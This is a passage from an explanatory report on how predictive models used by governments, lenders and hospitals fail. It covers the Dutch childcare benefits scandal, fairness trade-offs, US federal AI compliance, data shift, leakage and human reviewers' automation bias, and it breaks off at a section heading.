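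Most of these systems are also too new for their safety record to be strong evidence, and many only advise people. Major accidents are so rare that a dangerous system could easily run for several years without one.

The industry has handled its older hazards differently. Since 1999 Norway's regulator has tracked warning signs such as gas leaks and loss of well control, and companies have used investigations of near misses to change their maintenance, procedures and training. Lootz and colleagues credit this with much of the long-term fall in the risk of major accidents. Companies could learn from AI errors in the same way if they reported cases where a model was wrong and another safeguard prevented an accident.

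## What happened when governments used learned models to score people?

Tax offices and welfare agencies handle far more claims than their staff can check, so some use a learned model to choose which to investigate. A high score doesn't usually stop anyone's payments by itself. The harm it does depends on what officials do next, what the law lets them demand and how easily people can appeal.

The best-documented cases are Dutch. The national tax authority scored parents who claimed childcare benefit, partly on whether they were Dutch citizens. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with a model that journalists later analyzed in detail. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, tested it on real applicants and then dropped it.

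### The childcare benefits model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a model that scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. The model was trained on past applications. Officials manually reviewed the applications it selected, without being given reasons for the high scores.

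One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Finance. Babies born in the Netherlands get this number when their parents register them, so a 35-year-old whose number is three years old has probably moved there from abroad. The number's age is therefore a proxy for nationality, meaning it looks neutral but is correlated with something sensitive. Deleting the citizenship input would have left this proxy in place.

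The tax authority stopped using the citizenship input in July 2018. Two years later the data protection authority found that using it had been discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive methods were available. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance, the tax authority didn't adopt an assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021, about eight years after introducing the model.

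Childcare providers were the first to notice a problem. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of foreign origin, lost the benefit. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw then investigated, as the tax publisher Nextens reported.

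The scandal had tens of thousands of victims, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. One mother, Chermaine Leysner, told Politico journalist Heikkilä that it took nine years of her life. She suffered from depression and burnout, separated from her children's father, and sometimes had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

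The model affected who got extra scrutiny, but a review alone would not have ruined anyone. The worst losses came from a rule that let the tax authority reclaim a whole year's benefit if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare fees. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and couldn't document a €300 payment could have to repay all €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed a few hundred euros at most. The courts upheld the rule until 2019, so appeals seldom helped before then.

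Some parents were in trouble before the tax authority introduced the model. Leysner's bill, for example, arrived a year earlier, in 2012. The spreadsheet is also better evidence about the officials than about the model, because it listed second nationalities, while the model's input recorded only whether someone was Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights received several dozen complaints that enforcement was discriminatory as well as harsh, according to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies.

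The model probably caused some of the discrimination, while the rules and the failed appeals caused most of the financial ruin. If the tax authority had picked parents at random and kept the rule, it would still have ruined families, though probably fewer immigrant ones. Changing the rule but not the model would still have left immigrants facing more checks, but most checks would have ended in small corrections.

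Two other scandals show how much damage automation can do with little or no machine learning. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with their benefit claims. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without earning anything would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming. The government used this method to unlawfully demand about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

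Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud from 2013 to 2015, often with no human review. The state later checked 22,427 of these automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. Both systems needed someone to check the evidence before demanding money, and better training data would not have fixed either one.

### Rotterdam's welfare scores

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began scoring all of them for fraud risk with a model built by the consulting firm Accenture. The model was trained on about 12,700 past investigations and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, relationships, mental health history and ability in Dutch. The city investigated people with high scores, and investigators could cut or stop these people's benefits if they found a breach of the rules.

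The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of a government system for scoring people. Rotterdam eventually provided enough for Lighthouse and WIRED magazine to run the model themselves. They could change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each tended to raise it.

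As with a lender's records, the training data included outcomes only for people the city had already selected for investigation. If investigators had examined single mothers more closely than other people, they would have found more mistakes in the mothers' cases, and the model would have learned to treat single mothers as risky.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after the city's audit office warned that it could produce biased results. Lighthouse Reports says the city had investigated hundreds of people a year because of their scores. The number who would have escaped investigation under the city's older methods is much harder to determine.

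Denmark has used a model to find people who moved abroad while still claiming benefits, with nationality as an input. Amnesty International says 90% of the cases it prompted were not fraud, Fortune (2024) reported, which implies a positive predictive value of about 10%. That could still be ten times better than picking recipients at random if only 1% had moved away, but it means investigating nine innocent people for each guilty one, and choosing them partly by nationality. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reported.

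### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer review. MIT Technology Review and Trouw reported on the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can read, limited it to 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous claims, and left out nationality and gender. It also hired outside reviewers and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

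The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and most of the difference disappeared in tests.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city dropped Smart Check that November.

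Some of the reversal may have been chance, since a pilot of that size produces few wrong flags in each group. But Amsterdam didn't need to explain the reversal to make its decision. The model was no better than the caseworkers, so the city had little reason to accept any risk of discrimination.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam wanted to stop its model from wrongly flagging one group more often than another. This goal can conflict with other reasonable definitions of fairness.

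Suppose 10% of the people in group A and 20% of those in group B have broken the rules. A model has a sensitivity of 60% in both groups, and its flags are right half the time in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Broke the rules | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Innocent people | 900 | 800 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 6.7% | 15% |

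A flag means the same thing in both groups, but an innocent person in group B is more than twice as likely to get one. The last row is the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. With *p* for the share who broke the rules and PPV for positive predictive value, it follows from the other figures:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

If *p* differs between the groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless the model makes no false accusations. Lowering group B's false-positive rate to 6.7% while keeping the same sensitivity would make 69% of its flags correct, compared with 50% in group A, so a flagged person in group A would be more likely to be innocent than one in group B.

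Chouldechova (2017) set out this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If two groups have different base rates and the model predicts imperfectly, its scores can't be calibrated within each group while also having the same average in both groups for true cases and the same average in both groups for non-cases.

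### Which measure should count?

US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23% of White defendants who didn't. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica's figures were correct.

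Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal false-positive rates are a poor test of discrimination. Even if the scores are accurate and everyone faces the same threshold, the rates can differ because more people in one group are close to that threshold. Equalising the rates may then require a different threshold for each group, so two people with the same risk could be treated differently.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman replies that predictive value mainly concerns what an official should believe about a flagged person, whereas fairness concerns how the state treats people. An innocent parent cares more about the chance of being wrongly accused than about whether flags are equally reliable for everyone.

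Hellman's argument seems stronger for fraud investigations that can cost someone their income. But both sides need to know who broke the rules, and agencies often don't. Suppose 10% of each group cheats, and a city investigates 20% of group A and 40% of group B at random. It will catch 2% of group A and 4% of group B. If it treats everyone else as honest, group B will appear to cheat twice as much, and every fairness measure based on those records will be wrong.

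An agency can also make the choice matter less by reducing the harm of a false flag. A gap between 6.7% and 15% is much easier to accept if a flag leads to a phone call that helps a parent correct a form than if it stops the parent's payments.

### Where scores have helped

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from child protection. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) describes a randomised trial in which US social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They could see a model's risk score for some reports, chosen at random. Children in those reports had 32% fewer hospital stays for injuries than the other children, and racial disparities in contact with the agency narrowed.

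The workers who could see the model's score didn't investigate a larger share of the children it rated as high-risk. Their notes suggest that having the score let them pay more attention to other facts. Because such injuries are rare and this explanation was unexpected, other agencies should repeat the trial before relying on an effect that large.

Tax audits show how much it can matter what a model is trained to predict. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though the IRS didn't use race to select them. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-income workers.

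Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 30% chance of owing an extra $10,000. A model that ranks taxpayers by their chance of an error would select the first, for an expected gain of $400, while one that ranks them by expected unpaid tax would select the second, for an expected gain of $3,000. In simulated audits of people claiming the credit, selecting for the most unpaid tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Training models to predict the amount of unpaid tax instead of the chance of an error could therefore make audits of people claiming the credit both fairer and more productive.

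### What US agencies must do

In April 2025 OMB issued a memorandum, M-25-21, with rules for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects things like someone's rights, safety or access to credit, jobs or public services. The definition includes AI that is one of several principal bases for a decision, and it applies even if a human oversees the decision. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it serves as such a basis in certain areas, including detecting fraud against government services.

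Suppose an agency buys a model to flag suspicious benefit claims. Before using it, the agency must test it under realistic conditions. If the vendor won't share the code or data, the agency can enter test cases and study the outputs. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the model's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the model reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

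Once the model is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide suitable human oversight and invite feedback. The people it affects must be able to get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal.

These steps might have revealed, before launch, that the Dutch tax authority's model used citizenship. But the memo sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify which fairness measure to use. It also can't soften a harsh repayment rule, so an agency could follow every step and still demand repayment of €10,000 because €300 was missing.

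Agencies can avoid the requirements in two main ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still follow the practices where it can. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency has to report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it.

### Who has complied

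Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining uses.

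Other agencies changed how they classified their tools. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools were no longer high-impact, which is easy to defend if staff use them for ordinary office work. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, whose tools can affect people's liberty, had not published updates when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security's tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs of their faces.

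Even a complete AI inventory entry may not show whether a tool works. GAO found that Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, but the inventory gives little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

Agencies have reported almost no waivers. FedScoop describes one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy didn't consider high-impact. Brookings had found required information missing for most deployed high-impact uses, so it seems more likely that many agencies were late, or relabeled uses to avoid needing a waiver, than that they were complying.

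Which uses of AI count as high-impact is still in dispute. The memo presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening for federal jobs is high-impact. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Some agencies may also lack the staff to do the checks. The IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and 65 were too sensitive to report publicly or were exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS uses AI to help select audits. GAO found that the agency's AI inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left it without enough skilled people to support or develop new tools. In September 2026 the IRS still hadn't assessed the risks of some uses, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management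 needs to be improved* (2026).

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general then found that the inventory left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The SBA has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to get better at identifying high-impact uses. Unless the SBA classifies the pilot as high-impact, the memo doesn't require it to offer borrowers the model flags a human review or an appeal.

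## Why do models that passed their tests fail in use?

Amsterdam's welfare model looked fair in tests but failed its pilot, Epic's sepsis alert missed two thirds of cases in Michigan, and Zillow's price forecasts caused its home-buying business to fail. Some failures like these happen because conditions changed after the test, and others because the test was misleading from the start. The usual remedy, retraining the model on newer data, helps when conditions have changed but can preserve most other faults or make them worse.

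### When the data change

Distribution shift comes in three forms, which often occur together.

A model can fail because its inputs no longer resemble its training data. A lender that starts advertising to students will get applicants with short credit histories, and the training data will include few people like them. Inputs can also change when the customers haven't. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every file gains an enquiry and the model overestimates many people's risk. Comparing current inputs with the training data reveals both kinds of change but doesn't distinguish between them, so somebody still has to find the cause.

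The base rate can change, meaning the share of people who have the outcome. Suppose 5% of borrowers defaulted in the training data and 10% do now, but defaulters look the same as they always did. The model still ranks applicants correctly, so its AUC doesn't change, but its probabilities are too low. The odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) need a correction:

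correct odds = predicted odds × (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ predicted odds × 2.1

When the model predicts an 8% risk of default, the applicant's actual risk is about 15.5%. A lender that refuses applicants with a risk above 12% would therefore approve a loan it should refuse. Lenders can detect this problem by comparing the average prediction with the observed default rate.

The relation between the inputs and the outcome can also change. The pandemic, for example, made a good credit history less useful for predicting whether US borrowers would repay their car loans. This kind of change is the hardest to detect because applicants may look exactly as they did before, and the difference appears only in whether they repay.

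A standard performance measure can miss a shift in the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need a hospital bed, then run on records from 2018 to 2023. The model's AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the six later years, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

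A hospital can estimate how many beds it will need tomorrow by adding up its patients' probabilities of admission. In a department with 150 patients a day, if every probability is off by 5 percentage points in the same direction, the estimate is off by 7.5 beds, even if the model ranks the patients perfectly. A manager who watched only the AUC, which measures only ranking, would have thought the model was improving.

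### The wrong label

US hospitals and insurers use models to choose patients for care programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

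The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the model was trained to predict patients' medical costs in the following year. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and sicker people usually cost more. The model looked fair when judged by its cost predictions. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

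But the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, even though the model didn't use race. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

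They also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

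A developer who chose among these models by how well they found high-cost patients would have picked the one that was worst at finding sick patients.

The model's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used past records, so it shows who the model would have selected but not whether those patients' health would have improved.

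*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have passed the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with other measures of health, including blood pressure and blood sugar. Those measurements matter because a count of diagnoses has a similar weakness to cost, since people who see doctors less often also get fewer diagnoses.

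### Leakage

Leakage means that a model's training or test data contain information about the answer that the model won't have in use. The antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model are one example. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink is an excellent clue in stored photographs, but it is missing from lesions that no doctor has examined.

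Splitting the data carelessly can also cause leakage. Suppose each patient in a dataset has five scans, and a developer puts a random 20% of all scans in the test set and the rest in the training set. If one of a patient's scans is in the test set, the chance that the other four are too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. So more than 99% of the test scans come from patients who also have scans in the training set. The model can score well by recognising these patients' anatomy, which doesn't help with new patients. Putting all of a patient's scans in the same set avoids this.

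Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews that had looked for such errors in published research:

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 62 | 62 |
| Medicine (one of several reviews) | 24 | 21 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |

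These shares probably don't represent machine-learning research as a whole, since reviewers tend to look where they suspect a problem. The papers also describe research models, many of which never reach a hospital. Still, leakage is common enough that a buyer should ask about it, especially when a vendor reports a surprisingly high AUC.

The most direct check for leakage is to rebuild each record as it stood at the moment of prediction and remove anything that staff entered later. Even without leakage, a model's performance depends on how far ahead it predicts. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, one model had an AUC of 0.958 at the onset of kidney injury but 0.806 three days earlier, and at a second site its AUC three days before onset was 0.765. The two lower figures are the relevant ones for a hospital that wants three days' warning.

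### Equal in testing, different in use

Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same data gives two different models. If both do equally well on cases held out of training, the developer has no obvious reason to prefer one. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because the data and the test don't specify which of many possible models the developer gets.

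For example, suppose a model predicts *a* × *A* + *b* × *B*, where *A* and *B* are two facts about a patient that are always equal in the training data. Any weights *a* and *b* that add up to 1 give the same predictions on that data. Testing on held-out patients can't distinguish between these weights, because *A* and *B* are equal for them too. But if a patient at another hospital has *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, the prediction is *a*, which could be 0, 1 or anything in between.

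The researchers found the same effect in models designed for real use. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The models' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera type didn't easily explain the difference. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

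They also trained 15 models to warn of kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. The researchers then shifted the times in the test records by some hours and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The models did worse, some much worse than others. Two models that differed only in their random start each changed many of their decisions, mostly in different cases.

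These changes to the records were artificial, and the time of a test does carry some medical information. But hospitals have different routines for taking blood, so a model that depends on one hospital's routine may fail at another. A version trained without the time of day avoids this dependence and did just as well on the ordinary test.

Developers can look for underspecification by training several copies of a model and giving them all stress tests, which imitate difficult conditions in use. But they have to know which conditions to imitate. The differences between the ten eye models, for example, appeared only when someone tested them with a new camera.

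### Predictions that change the outcome

If a hospital acts on a model's warnings, it changes the outcomes it will later use to judge or retrain the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative.

Suppose 40% of a group of patients would deteriorate without early treatment, and treatment halves that to 20%. The hospital uses a model that alerts staff when predicted risk is above 30%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so staff treat the patients and 20% deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on those records. The new model predicts 20% and raises no alerts, so the next patients go untreated and 40% of them deteriorate. Retraining on their records raises the prediction to 40% again, and the alerts resume.

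No prediction is correct once this hospital acts on it, because patients with a predicted risk above 30% are treated and their risk falls to 20%, while those with a predicted risk below 30% go untreated and their risk is 40%. If treatment had lowered the risk only to 35%, the retrained model would have predicted 35%, the alerts would have continued and the prediction would have stayed correct.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that retraining leads to such a model if the model's influence on the data is small enough and certain other conditions hold. When the influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally infeasible to find, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

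Hardt (2026) argues in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can settle despite a model's strong influence on the outcome if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a recommended item. This part can be small compared with the model's influence. That may explain why many real systems don't swing back and forth, but it doesn't apply to the hospital in the example, where no stable prediction exists.

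Doctors can misread even a stable model. With a threshold of 10%, the same hospital's model would settle at a predicted risk of 20%, which is correct for patients who get early treatment. A doctor who read it as the risk without treatment might decide to wait, just as doctors using the pneumonia models could have sent asthmatics home. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) warn of such "causal blind spots" when prediction models guide treatment.

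The best-known measurements come from a simulation in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, which used data on 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. The study simulated retraining a model, introducing one model after another, and using two models at once. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, and that no method of updating worked in every case. Real losses could be smaller or larger, depending on how often staff act on a prediction and how much their actions help.

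One model's alerts can also distort the data that another learns from. If a kidney-injury alert saves some patients' lives, a model that predicts deaths will learn from data in which kidney injury looks less dangerous than it is. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients a prediction has affected. Without that record, nobody can tell patients whom an alert saved from those who were never in danger.

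A hospital could get cleaner data by withholding alerts from some patients at random, much as some lenders accept a few applicants at random. But withholding alerts is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they save lives.

### Broken inputs

A model can also fail because another system sends it the wrong data. Equifax, a US credit bureau, sells lenders credit scores and the facts used to calculate them. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that ran its scoring models. Equifax then calculated some date-based inputs, such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one.

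Equifax had put "test code" into a live system, according to *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a document from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The error lasted until 8 April. The CFPB (2025) reports that more than 600,000 people had credit scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may have been offered worse credit terms. Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in how it handled disputes and identity theft.

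The scoring models hadn't changed, so validating them again would not have found the fault. A lender that received the scores might reasonably have concluded that its applicants had become riskier. Equifax could have caught the error before release, without knowing who later repaid, by scoring the same people with the old and new code on the same day and comparing the results.

### An alarm that stays quiet

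Lenders can't wait for outcomes to check a model, so they commonly watch for changes in its inputs and scores with the population stability index. The index compares the share of people in each score band now, *P*, with the share when the lender built the model, *q*:

population stability index = sum over all bands of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P* ÷ *q*)

Suppose the low, medium and high-risk bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of customers at the start, and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%:

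| Band | At the start | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The index here is about 0.06, which counts as no substantial change even though the high-risk band has grown by half.

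Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the rule ignores the number of customers and bands. Ordinary significance tests are instead too sensitive to the number of customers, so in a large enough group even a trivial change is statistically significant. In their example, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. This change is significant in a standard test, with a *p*-value of 0.15%, but the stability index is only about 0.0001.

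A more serious weakness is that the index doesn't use outcomes at all. Suppose the lender has 10,000 customers in the bands above, and that 1%, 4% and 10% of the people in them used to default. Then the economy changes, and 5% of customers in every band default:

| Band | Customers now | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 120 | 150 |
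| High risk | 3,000 | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 460 | 500 |

The index is still 0.063, but the AUC of the bands has fallen from 0.74 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The total number of defaults also looks fairly normal, because the errors in the low- and high-risk bands mostly cancel out. The lender would have to compare predicted and actual defaults within each band to see that the model no longer works.

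If the label is default within 12 months, a lender also has to wait a year to fully check this month's loans. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month will have made another 12,000 by then. It can look at missed first payments in the meantime, but they are only an early hint of who will default.

The wait is longer when there are few cases. Among 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5%, the lender expects five defaults. Ten or more would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so ten is a sensible alarm level. But if the true risk had doubled to 10%, the lender would still see fewer than ten defaults about 45% of the time and miss the change.

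### Retraining

Retraining works well when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed and the developer has enough recent outcomes. In the simulation of hospital admissions, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months brought no further gain (0.892).

A lender may not have recent outcomes when it needs them most. If it labels each loan by its outcome after 12 months, a model retrained in March 2021 would have had almost no loans made during the pandemic to learn from. Loans from an unusual period can also make a model less accurate later, if it still relies on patterns from that period after conditions return to normal.

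Retraining is not the right repair for every fault. Retraining the care-programme model on newer costs would only have made it better at predicting costs. A model retrained on Equifax's faulty inputs could have learned to compensate for them, and would then have been wrong once Equifax corrected the dates. If only the base rate has changed, adjusting the model's probabilities is enough and is less risky than replacing the model.

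Each retraining also produces a new model, which may behave differently from the old one outside the standard test even if their scores match. The developer therefore has to repeat the stress tests. It can also run the new model alongside the old one without acting on the new model's output. If the two models' outputs would lead to different decisions for 3% of 10,000 applicants, a reviewer can examine those 300 cases before the new model is used.

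## Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

Monitoring and retraining miss some errors, so regulators and firms often have a person oversee the model to catch the rest. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government.

People catch some of a model's mistakes, but in experiments they have also accepted a lot of its wrong advice and rejected good advice. On average, a person working with a model has been less accurate than the better of the two working alone.

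### Approving, supervising and hearing appeals

A person who approves each decision needs enough time to examine the case. In an experiment described below, radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 cases a day would take almost six people working eight hours each. One person reviewing all of them in eight hours would have 29 seconds for each. The reviewer also needs the skill to judge the case, some information the model lacks, and the authority to disagree with the model.

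Feedback on reviewers' work is hard to provide. If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 99% of the time, so a firm can't use overall accuracy to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. It could instead mix in some cases with known errors and check which reviewers catch them.

A supervisor watches many decisions and steps in when something goes wrong. This takes less time per decision, but the supervisor needs a sign of trouble that doesn't come from the model and a quick way to stop the model. Someone supervising a refinery controller can watch the pressure, but a credit model's supervisor may see nothing unusual until borrowers default a year later.

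A reviewer who hears appeals can spend longer on each case, and the person appealing can supply new facts. But people have to know about a decision before they can contest it, so a patient can't appeal against a missed cancer until someone finds it. People also don't appeal against mistakes in their favour. The reviewer must also be able to change the result, or appeals will fail as they did for most of the Dutch parents who had to repay childcare benefit.

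### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

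| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of those mammograms correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. Even the best group would have done hardly better than someone who accepted every suggestion.

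A hospital would be unlikely to buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, so the figures don't apply directly to practice. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but radiologists who rarely encountered one might also be less likely to notice it.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch a model's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. The AI had marked harmless features on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as normal without the AI but only 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that the AI's mistakes don't affect experts.

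Warnings and training don't reliably stop reviewers from following a model's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% did. Those who got answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free answers. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

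### Two opinions from one X-ray

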